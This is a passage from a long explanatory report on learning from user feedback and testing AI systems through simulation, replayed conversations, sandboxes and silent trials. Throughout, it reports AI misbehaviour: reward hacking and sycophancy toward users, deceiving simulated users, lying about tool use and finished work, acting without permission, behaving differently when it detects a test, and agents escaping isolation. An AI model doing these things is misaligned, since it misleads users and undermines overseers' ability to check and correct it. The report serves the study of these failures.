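| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished talking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. For every 100,000 messages, this version received about 28 more hearts than the original and produced about 2,080 more responses containing "bye". Real users rated it highest, although it had the worst reward hacking. The test can't show whether they liked the goodbyes or only the more cheerful tone that came with them.

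Hearts also caused a safety problem. Users rarely give them to refusals, so the predictor sometimes gave low scores to answers that correctly refused a request. Removing such examples from its training data hardly helped, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

Even if most users reacted badly to tricks, a model could still learn to use them on the rest. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports experiments in which models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive simulated users for better ratings. The experiments included a setting where only 2% of users were vulnerable. A company that looked at average satisfaction could easily miss harm to such a small group.

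Cursor's argument is more convincing for code than for conversation, since a program that crashes gives the programmer a reason to complain however pleasant the model's replies were. But a user will probably keep a working edit that contains a security hole, because nothing appears to be wrong. Live feedback is also safer when a mistake does little harm and the reaction is close to what the product is for. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where users can ignore a bad suggestion. In a ten-day A/B test, training the system daily on users' clicks raised the rate at which people clicked on its suggestions.

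Cursor has since added a training signal that doesn't depend on users. In a long task with hundreds of tool calls, one mistaken call barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor inserted a written hint, such as a list of available tools, at the step where the mistake occurred. The hint makes a teacher model less likely to call the wrong tool, and training then moves Composer towards the teacher's choice at that step only. This correction is much more precise than one based on an annoyed message at the end of the task.

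### Reading complaints without training on them

A company can also use reactions to find out what went wrong, without turning them into a reward. Liu, Zhang and Choi studied two collections of chatbot conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, whose subtitle describes users' feedback as a way to understand users but a noisy signal for learning.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed that uses users' reactions to find failures nobody thought to test for. AI models acting as judges read past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and look for places where the user's mood got worse. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something to cause this, quote the evidence and rate the severity from 0 to 7. They also group similar cases so that researchers can see patterns. The judges use the user's mood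 only to decide where to look, and OpenAI does not train ChatGPT to improve it.

OpenAI's models were about twice as likely to break the company's published rules for them in conversations where the mood worsened. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, without making clear whether it should remove single cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, with no backup, and the user lost everything. Only the user's reaction revealed the misunderstanding. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and reported progress while the user waited for hours. A third user got the same follow-up question in eight consecutive messages, each of which would have been fine by itself.

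With this approach, the model that customers use stays frozen while people learn from its mistakes. They can write a new test, correct an instruction or train a new version, and check the result before release. But customers may keep running into a known error until the correction is ready, whereas Cursor could in principle remove it the same day.

The method also can miss problems that don't upset users, because it starts with users who become unhappy. Someone who enjoyed being flattered by GPT-4o might never have triggered it. It caught one of Sheahan's examples partly by luck. A user wanted help with a message asking another person for a gift card, which is a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because the message described the writer as distressed, and only then identified the possible scam.

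The judges have improved quickly. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than the older o3 and o1 while avoiding false alarms, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, it reproduced differences that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This is a useful check on the method, though problems that nobody has noticed yet are harder to find.

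### How quickly companies noticed and recovered

| Case | Time to notice | People exposed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About two days after full release | Up to 500 million weekly users | Rollback in about 24 hours, to a version that was also sycophantic |
| Goblins | About four months from the first clear sighting to the removal of Nerdy | Users of several successive models | New reward and filtered data, plus an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex |
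| Composer's reward hacks | Not published | Not published | New rewards, with a new checkpoint possible in about five hours |
| Meta's goodbyes | During analysis of the A/B test | Test users, who sent at least a million prompts to that version | Less weight on hearts |

OpenAI noticed the flattery fastest because it was extreme and reached everyone at once. Mentions of goblins increased slowly, and a single mention in an answer looks like a joke. Gradual changes are therefore harder to catch, even when they come from the same kind of training, and a product that changes several times a day could accumulate many of them.

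How easily a company can reverse a fault depends partly on where the fault has spread. Meta could choose a different version because only test users had the bad one. OpenAI could restore an old GPT-4o in a day, but no recent version both lacked the fault and had the abilities OpenAI wanted to keep. Restoring an old model would not have removed the goblins from the training examples for the next model. Cursor can replace a checkpoint quickly, but if it corrects a reward without checking what the model has already learned from it, the model may keep some of the habit.

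### After the promises

OpenAI kept measuring how often people came back. GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less, and some of them complained that it was cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Even a company with a good test for sycophancy can be under pressure to accept a little more of it.

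The problem extends beyond one company. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian technology report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford University study of how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. For example, the newest models hardly ever invent references. But three weaknesses had become worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

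In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for investigating and disclosing unwanted behaviour in its models. It came with six reports on cases from the previous six months, which went further than the release notes OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update.

Later that month the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report. The model was less "lazy" than before, but it was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up when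 the task gets difficult. Nothing in the report links these problems to training on users' reactions. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI treated bad behaviour as a reason not to release a model that had improved in other ways.

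## Can the system make its mistakes in simulation instead?

In most of these cases, customers ran into the faults before the company understood them. A developer could avoid this by running the system with simulated customers first, so that it makes its mistakes, and perhaps learns from them, before anyone depends on it. How much this helps depends on how closely the simulation resembles real use.

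### What a developer has to imitate

An airline that wants to simulate a day's work for its refund agent needs tools that respond as the real payment software would. It also needs simulated customers and realistic surroundings, such as bookings, cancelled flights and occasional network failures.

Some kinds of work are much easier to simulate than others. A coding assistant mostly deals with files and commands, and a developer can copy the files and run the commands on a spare computer. Jackson and colleagues give this as one reason simulated training has worked so well for coding, and say faithful simulations are much harder to build for robotics. A simulated kitchen, for example, would have to accurately reproduce how a wet glass slips in a robot's gripper.

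Even in coding, Cursor considers the user the hardest part to model, so it also trains Composer on real customers' reactions. A computer usually responds the same way to the same command in the same state, but a programmer might misread an answer, forget to mention a requirement or give up halfway through.

### How simulated customers behave

Developers often use a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic this is by recruiting 451 people to act as customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench. The researchers compared them with 31 models playing the same role, keeping the agent and the scoring the same. They rated how closely the models matched people on an index from 0 to 100, which combines six measures, including how customers write, how they react to the agent's mistakes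 and how they rate it afterwards. People compared with each other scored 92.7, while the best model scored 76.0.

The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly tried something else, while people were more likely to push back. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. The simulated customers also gave higher ratings, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, perhaps because developers train them to be clear and helpful, which customers often aren't. The real gap may be wider, since the participants were acting out instructions and had no money of their own at stake.

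Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate could change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. They also ran the shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones, so an operator can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulations were least realistic for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An airline with many such customers could approve an agent that works noticeably worse for them.

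These errors matter even more if the system learns from the simulation. If simulated customers always give their booking number in the first message, an agent that trains on them gets no practice in asking for it.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI gets around some of these problems by reusing messages that real people wrote. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced the method, called Deployment Simulation, in June, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in more detail. It has five steps:

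1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying information.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
3. The candidate model writes a new reply.
4. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model then classifies the replies using fixed definitions, and the share in each category becomes the forecast.
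5. After release, OpenAI applies the same definitions to real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

For example, if the model lies about using a tool in 20 of 100,000 new replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models and tracked 20 categories, from sexual content to claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI made its forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the real rates. It registered a first set in March 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts in April, when the model was already in use. It reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

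### How accurate were the forecasts?

The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big. Across 60 comparisons of forecast and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. For that model alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The individual categories show more clearly where the simulation helped:

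| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have shown. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Its worst error was to underestimate calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something.

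The simulation's forecasts were better than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

OpenAI also compared the simulation with its usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses involved extremism, where the prompts drew no violations from any model and so couldn't show a change. When the rate changed by less, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change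 a lot, so it can't count on 92% accuracy for any particular forecast.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that responded differently. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they think was the main difference. The forecast and the later measurement also use the same definitions, so if the classifying model misses a subtle kind of lie, it misses it both times and the forecast still looks accurate.

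Like any test on a sample, the method will probably miss rare failures, such as one that happens once in ten million conversations. But it can find unexpected failures that are more common. OpenAI says its audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the company released GPT-5.1, the first model to do this.

Another limitation for an operator such as the airline is that the sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that reached the models through other companies' software. OpenAI's forecasts are therefore of little use for predicting how a new version will handle refund requests. The airline could instead replay its own past conversations with the new version before installing it, and check which kinds of request it handles worse.

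### Simulating the tools as well

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model also uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can depend on files that have since changed. OpenAI could let the candidate use the live systems, but the candidate might leak data or damage files during the test.

Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. This simulator had access to a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool calls and their responses. It also had read-only access to network services. When a command needed only the code, the simulator could run it on the copy and return the real result.

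The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they simulated GPT-5.4 doing its own past work, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

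The original transcript is less helpful if the new model solves the task differently. Suppose the old CodeBot edited a file by hand and the new one runs a script to change every file at once. The simulator has no record of what that script would do, and if it invents a success message, the test may miss a serious mistake. Running the script on a copy of the code would catch the mistake, but there may be no safe copy of a customer's database or a payment service.

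### Can outsiders run the same test?

Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to share them. For each of three models, they replaced the last reply in 100,000 conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would behave better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

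The public data was much less useful for the kinds of misbehaviour most common in agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for six such categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. This isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

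They also used WildChat to compare models from four companies. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. However, an OpenAI model graded the WildChat replies and may have favoured OpenAI's models. Outsiders can therefore use public data to make rough comparisons between chatbots, but they would need newer conversations that include tool use to judge agents.

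### Screening agents at a bank

Nubank, a large Brazilian digital bank, uses simulation to choose which versions of a customer service agent to test in a live trial. The agent handles bank card requests, such as replacing a lost card. A commercial simulator called Snowglobe simulates the customers and generates the responses of the bank's software, so the agent can appear to order a new card without changing anyone's account (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026, *Screen Before You Serve*). Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

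The simulated customers were easy to tell from real ones. They wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and sent twice as many messages. Seven of the bank's specialists read 100 transcripts and correctly identified 77 as real or simulated.

Nubank mainly wanted to know whether simulation could rank versions of the agent. In a test on four earlier versions, the simulation ranked the best and worst correctly but swapped the middle two. Its scores had a 0.74 correlation with the real ones, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high, but a random ranking of four versions would do at least as well one time in six. A plain language model without Snowglobe's planning ranked the best version last.

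The live trials are stronger evidence that the screening was useful. Nubank simulated five versions of a new agent and counted how often each one transferred a customer to a human unnecessarily. The starting version did so in 22.4% of conversations. Two versions that developers revised by hand were worse, at 34.0%, and one they revised using examples from the simulation reached 16.0%. When Nubank tried this last version on real customers, the share who solved their problem without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the agent it replaced. Its net promoter score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not) was 36.69 points higher. The old agent covered a narrower range of requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to simulation.

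In a second round, Nubank tried 29 configurations of cheaply available open models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The configuration it chose, based on Qwen3.5, failed a check on retrieving the right information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in service. Because these failures appeared in simulation, the team could reduce them by rewriting the agent's instructions before testing it on customers. In that test, the share of customers who solved their problem without a human rose by a further 8.82 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

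Because the simulator generated the tools' responses, the tests left out the bank's real software. Alcobaça and colleagues say they did not test its behaviour, delays, lasting changes to records or side effects. For example, if the real system is slow to confirm a card order, the agent might order again and the customer would get two cards. This fault won't appear in simulation if the simulated tool always responds promptly. Nubank would have to find such problems by testing the software separately or in the live trial.

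### When the model recognises a test

A simulation can also fail because the model detects that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Monitoring the model more closely after release may not make up for this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

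A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily act differently. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure the effect of such suspicion by looking at the model's internal activity (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). In 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice or action, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, an operator can't tell how much to discount a good test result.

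Replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, but at least 98.9% of transcripts from each of the traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it usually recognised those tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". A replayed conversation starts with whatever a real person typed, including the vague requests and changes of subject that test writers tend to leave out.

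The researchers also looked for reasoning about how the model's work might be checked or graded. This appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, a similar share of replayed ones, and up to 76% of traditional test transcripts. The results apply to GPT-5.2, and a later model might notice details that it missed, especially odd responses from simulated tools. Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test and decided they were simulated.

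### What people would have said next

A replay ends after one reply because everything the user wrote afterwards answered the old model. If the old refund agent turned a customer down, the next message might be "Fine, I'll phone instead", which makes no sense if the new agent has offered a voucher. In early experiments, OpenAI tried simulating several turns but did not get meaningfully better forecasts.

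Generating one reply per conversation may be enough to estimate how often a model lies or breaks a content rule, but it can't show harm that builds up as people react. If OpenAI had used the flattering version of GPT-4o to replay old conversations and checked the replies for sycophancy, it would probably have seen the flattery. It wouldn't have learned whether users would come back more often, rely on the model more or start bringing it different problems.

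Users may also change what they ask for when a system improves. If the refund agent gains the ability to rebook flights, customers will bring it problems that don't appear in the old records. Changes in users' requests caused only modest errors in OpenAI's study, but each model in that study did much the same job as the one before it. Williams and colleagues caution that the results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

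Driving simulators have a similar problem when they replay recorded traffic, as in the 2026 ContinualDrive tests described earlier. If the planner brakes sooner than the recorded car did, the car behind follows its recording and can run into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. The simulator can also fail to reveal a fault, because its other cars don't react to a sudden swerve that might startle a real driver into a crash. A planner's score could therefore be too low or too high.

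The difficulty is greater for a system that learns. A replayed conversation records what the old system did, but the new system would have written different notes and received different corrections. After a month, it might have become a different system from the one tested on the replay.

### Giving a learning system a practice history

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose generating the missing history in a sandbox. Evaluators could start 100 copies of CodeBot, give each one a simulated year of work, and let it learn the same way it would in deployment. At the end of every simulated month, they would pause learning and run the same tests on every copy. This would show how each copy's abilities and habits changed over time. If four copies stopped refusing to write malware after six months, the evaluators could look for what those four histories had in common.

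The copies' experience could come from three sources. Evaluators could write the sequence of tasks, including an attacker's attempts to change CodeBot gradually. Simulated users could react to what CodeBot does, so that its earlier answers affect later requests. Or CodeBot could choose some of its own tasks. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated users or CodeBot's own review of its work.

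Pacchiardi and colleagues would also use these histories to train a monitor that predicts how a real copy will change. The monitor would use the copy's current state and upcoming work to estimate, for example, the chance that the copy will refuse less often next month. An operator could then pause learning before the change happened. These forecasts would fail if tiny differences between copies grew quickly, or if real copies ended up in states that no sandbox copy had reached.

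Testing 100 copies 12 times each, with 1,000 questions per test, would take 1.2 million answers, on top of the simulated work itself. A large developer could do this occasionally, but would have trouble repeating it whenever it changed the underlying model. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues described earlier were a small version of the idea, with agents collecting notes from harmless tasks before facing harmful ones. General sandboxes of this kind are still a proposal.

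The simulated users would probably be the weakest part. If they are slightly too patient, a single test gives a slightly high score, but over a simulated year CodeBot would keep learning from people who explain themselves clearly and never lose their temper. It could then develop habits that real customers would not have taught it. A copy that recognised the sandbox might also choose different tasks there. Evaluators could check for this by following a sample of real accounts after release and running the same monthly tests on them. If many of those accounts changed in ways that none of the 100 copies had, the practice histories were not realistic enough.

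## Can a sandbox or a silent trial contain the errors?

Simulated customers and tools may behave differently from real ones. A developer can reduce the difference by connecting a test to real data and services, but the test can then do real damage. If an airline tests a new refund agent on a copy of last month's bookings, the agent can't pay anyone by mistake, but it won't encounter a booking that a partner airline changed this morning. If the agent can use the live payment service, the airline will learn how the two work together, but the agent might send money to the wrong person.

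Developers therefore tend to give a system little access at first and then add more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting with offline tests and simulators, moving to shadow mode, and only then using a small share of live traffic.

### A sealed sandbox

A sandbox is an environment in which a system can act without affecting anything outside it. CodeBot could work there on copies of a customer's code and database. If it deletes a table, the developer restores the copy and learns that CodeBot sometimes deletes tables. Sandboxes are good at revealing mistakes like this one, which leave visible damage in the files, but worse at revealing errors that depend on timing, on how busy other services are, or on data that changes constantly.

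Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured this difference on a simulated robot that handles objects. They repeatedly upgraded its skills and deliberately included faulty versions. Sandbox tests found 60% of the detected faults, and the other 40% appeared only in shadow mode. The sandbox missed every case in which an upgrade made the robot retry actions erratically, because those retries depended on the timing of live inputs. The "live" inputs also came from a simulator, so the proportions could differ for a real robot.

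The sandbox was still the more useful of the two. Qin and colleagues estimate that 12.5% of the upgrades put into service would have led to unsafe behaviour without the sandbox, compared with 6.2% without shadow mode and none with all their checks. But the checks removed much of the benefit of upgrading. The robot succeeded at 65.5% of tasks with no upgrades, 67.4% with checked upgrades, and 72.9% when every upgrade went straight into service, although results varied widely between runs.

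Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when AI agents in an evaluation reached an outside company's systems.

### Running silently on live inputs

In shadow mode, the candidate system receives live inputs and someone records its outputs, but the existing system or a person keeps making the decisions. Hospitals often call this a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies a lack of local evidence about how AI products perform as a major gap in medicine, and a silent trial can help provide that evidence.

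One such trial involved infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some cases clear up by themselves and others need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a Toronto children's hospital that predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need an operation. On held-back images from the original data, its AUC was 0.90, meaning it would score a random obstructed kidney higher than a random unobstructed one 90% of the time. From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new patients without showing doctors the results. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

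The new patients were younger on average, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. The researchers therefore gave the model each child's age and the kidney's side (left or right), but this barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining on both sets of images, the model had an AUC of about 0.91 in a second silent trial, though it still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

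None of these errors affected a child's treatment. A sandbox filled with copies of the original images would probably have missed the fault, because those copies would have been JPEGs too.

Shadow mode can also test the software that monitors an AI system. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a language-model agent's monitor, which looks for suspiciously repetitive text. On its first live run, it raised a false alarm about star ratings, which naturally look alike. The developers fixed the rule the same day, before the monitor could act on its alarms, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is good evidence that it won't raise false alarms, but does little to show that it would detect a real fault.

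### Actions that nobody takes

Silent trials work best when the outcome doesn't depend on the candidate model. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested, on 1,052 admissions over six months, a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, clinicians could not see the predictions. They therefore couldn't plan a discharge around a prediction and help make it come true. The hospital could then compare each prediction with the actual length of stay.

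A refund agent is harder to test this way because, as with replayed conversations, customers respond only to the agent in service. If that agent pays a refund that the candidate would have refused, staff can judge whether the refusal would have been correct. But the airline can't find out whether the customer would have sent a missing receipt, complained to a regulator or given up, so a candidate that learns from customers' reactions has none to learn from.

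People's reactions can also make an accurate warning useless. Some hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and many let staff mute the warnings for a while. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that one model's AUC fell to 0.53 when researchers took muting into account. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alarms early on, and staff who mute those may also miss the correct warning. The researchers modelled the muting rather than observing it, and they could not have observed it in a silent trial, because staff would have had no alerts to mute.

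Keeping a model silent can also do harm if the model is right. If it correctly predicts sepsis and nobody tells the doctor, the patient may wait longer for treatment. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that this complicates informed consent. Researchers could agree to pass on the most alarming predictions, but they could then no longer test the model silently on the patients who matter most.

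### Connecting a test to live services

Recording an action doesn't show how other software would have responded to it. A developer can find out by letting a candidate version call some live services while keeping its answers away from users. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this with its content recommendation system. Meta records a small sample of real requests, then sends the same ones to the current version of a service and to a changed version. Users see neither set of results. But both versions can call other services that are handling real users' requests at the same time, so a fault can spread beyond the test.

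In one case, a change to the service that ranks content made it send badly formatted data to a shared prediction service. To score 500 videos, the prediction service expects a table of 500 rows, each holding, for example, the 20 numbers that describe one video. The new code sent a single row. The server processes that received such requests stopped working and needed a restart. In another case, the test requests triggered an old bug in a shared ranking service. The bug appeared only when a request timed out at a particular moment. Such timeouts were rare in ordinary use, but the test caused them repeatedly.

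A test can do a lot of damage with very little traffic. Suppose a service with 100 servers handles a million requests. If 100 of those requests are malformed and each crashes a different server, 0.01% of the traffic stops the whole service.

The cause was also hard to find. A crash report showed which process had failed but not which experiment had sent the bad request, possibly from several services away. When an error record includes the experiment's identity, Meta can now use it to stop that experiment and leave the others running. This works best for services that the experiment calls directly.

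When Meta can keep an accurate copy of a service, it sends the test requests to the copy. Some services need too much specialised hardware to copy, or depend on data that changes too quickly, so Meta monitors them and stops an experiment if problems persist. It can also send all of an experiment's requests to one small group of servers, so that a crash there leaves the others working.

The copies of the ranking service handled billions of test requests a day with less than 1% of the original's capacity. Over 90 days, processes in these copies crashed more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the processes that served users. Many of these crashes were repeats, so there were far fewer separate faults.

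The monitors cancelled about 5% of one service's experiments over three months. About four-fifths of those cancellations came from a general check for crashes in the prediction service, which can stop an experiment that isn't causing them. Experiments typically ended one or two minutes after a monitor first detected a problem. That limits how long a fault lasts, but it is too slow to stop a request that disables a server immediately.

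For 81 days after all the protections were in place, Meta recorded no resource losses from the faults they targeted. The faults continued, so the protections contained them without necessarily making them rarer. Meta did not publish the size of the earlier losses, so it is hard to judge how much the protections saved.

An agent that pays refunds poses an extra problem because it changes records. Even Meta's tests had lasting side effects. Replayed requests, for example, made an outdated model appear to be still in use, which delayed its deletion. Nadgowda and colleagues say that changes to shared data need separate controls, such as blocking the operation. An airline could let its candidate agent look up live bookings but send refunds to a copy of the payment software. It would learn how the agent copes with a slow or missing booking record, but not how the real payment software handles the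 agent's refunds.

### Trying again after one real mistake

Some errors will reach users whatever tests a developer runs. The developer can study them safely afterwards if it saved the state of the task before the system started. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such snapshots to train small models for office and research work.

Suppose CodeBot writes a sales report and leaves out one quarter. The user points this out and moves on. CodeBot has learned that the report was bad, but it hasn't seen a better one. The snapshot method produces alternatives without asking the user again:

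1. The system saves a copy of the files before the agent begins.
2. The agent does the task once, and the user gives the result a score and a comment.
3. The agent attempts the task seven more times in isolated copies of the saved files, without seeing the user's feedback.
4. A frozen copy of the original model writes a checklist based on the task, the first attempt and the feedback, then uses it to score the seven new attempts.
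5. Training makes the agent more likely to work in the way that earned the higher scores.

Training depends on how far each attempt scores above or below the average of the seven. If the scorer inflates all seven scores by the same amount, the inflation cancels out.

The researchers tested the method on a stream of 1,800 research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks, then gave the resulting models 200 new tasks of each kind. This table shows the results for Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open model, on a scale from 0 to 100. REINFORCE++, the score-based method mentioned earlier, learned only from the first attempts.

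| Method | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| Snapshots | 41.2 | 46.8 |

Extra computing power explains only part of the advantage. When REINFORCE++ made twice as many updates, its score on research tasks rose to 38.4. The snapshot method also learned from fewer live tasks, reaching 34.6 after 500 research tasks, not far below REINFORCE++'s score after all 1,800. An operator could therefore get most of the improvement while exposing users to fewer early mistakes.

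The "user" in these tests was a larger language model with a hidden marking scheme, so its feedback was probably more consistent than a real person's. Training caused no clear loss in general abilities such as mathematics and programming. The researchers did not report whether the model still refused harmful requests.

### When the system marks its own work

The user judges only the first attempt, so the method depends on the system's own scores for the other seven. Tan and colleagues checked these scores on 100 research tasks. The attempts averaged 29.9 points, and the best of the seven reached 60.1. The attempt the system scored highest averaged 50.2, or 44.1 if the checklist did not use the user's feedback, so the system usually recognised a better attempt but often missed the best one. Its scores put about 16% of the attempts on the wrong side of their group's average, so training would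 have encouraged poor work or discouraged good work.

Small scoring errors can do only limited damage. Suppose every score is within ε of the attempt's true value, apart from an error shared by all seven attempts. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt then loses at most 2ε compared with choosing the best one. If ε is 0.05, an attempt worth 0.60 might score 0.55 while one worth 0.51 scores 0.56. The system would choose the worse attempt and lose 0.09, which is within the limit of 0.10. But the proof assumes a value for ε, and a scorer that misunderstands the task can make much larger errors.

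Bad feedback can cause such a misunderstanding. In one case, the agent received a misleading comment to rank results in reverse order, and the system copied this mistake into its checklist. The method still worked fairly well when 80% of the comments were misleading, raising the research score from 21.3 to about 29 in a short training run. But the researchers left the user's numerical scores correct.

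Models can also learn to exploit a scorer's weaknesses. When the researchers trained a model with REINFORCE++, it increasingly produced invalid files, such as plain text saved under a Word file name, because the simulated user still gave partial credit for the content. They stopped this by giving zero to any missing or invalid file. Simple checks are more reliable than another score from a language model, but many kinds of work can't be checked this way.

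The researchers also left out skills that needed network access, so a copy of the files was enough to recreate each task. An airline could restore a booking and let its agent try seven other replies to the same complaint, but the system would have to guess what the customer would have thought of them.

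## How much can a staged rollout catch before everyone is exposed?

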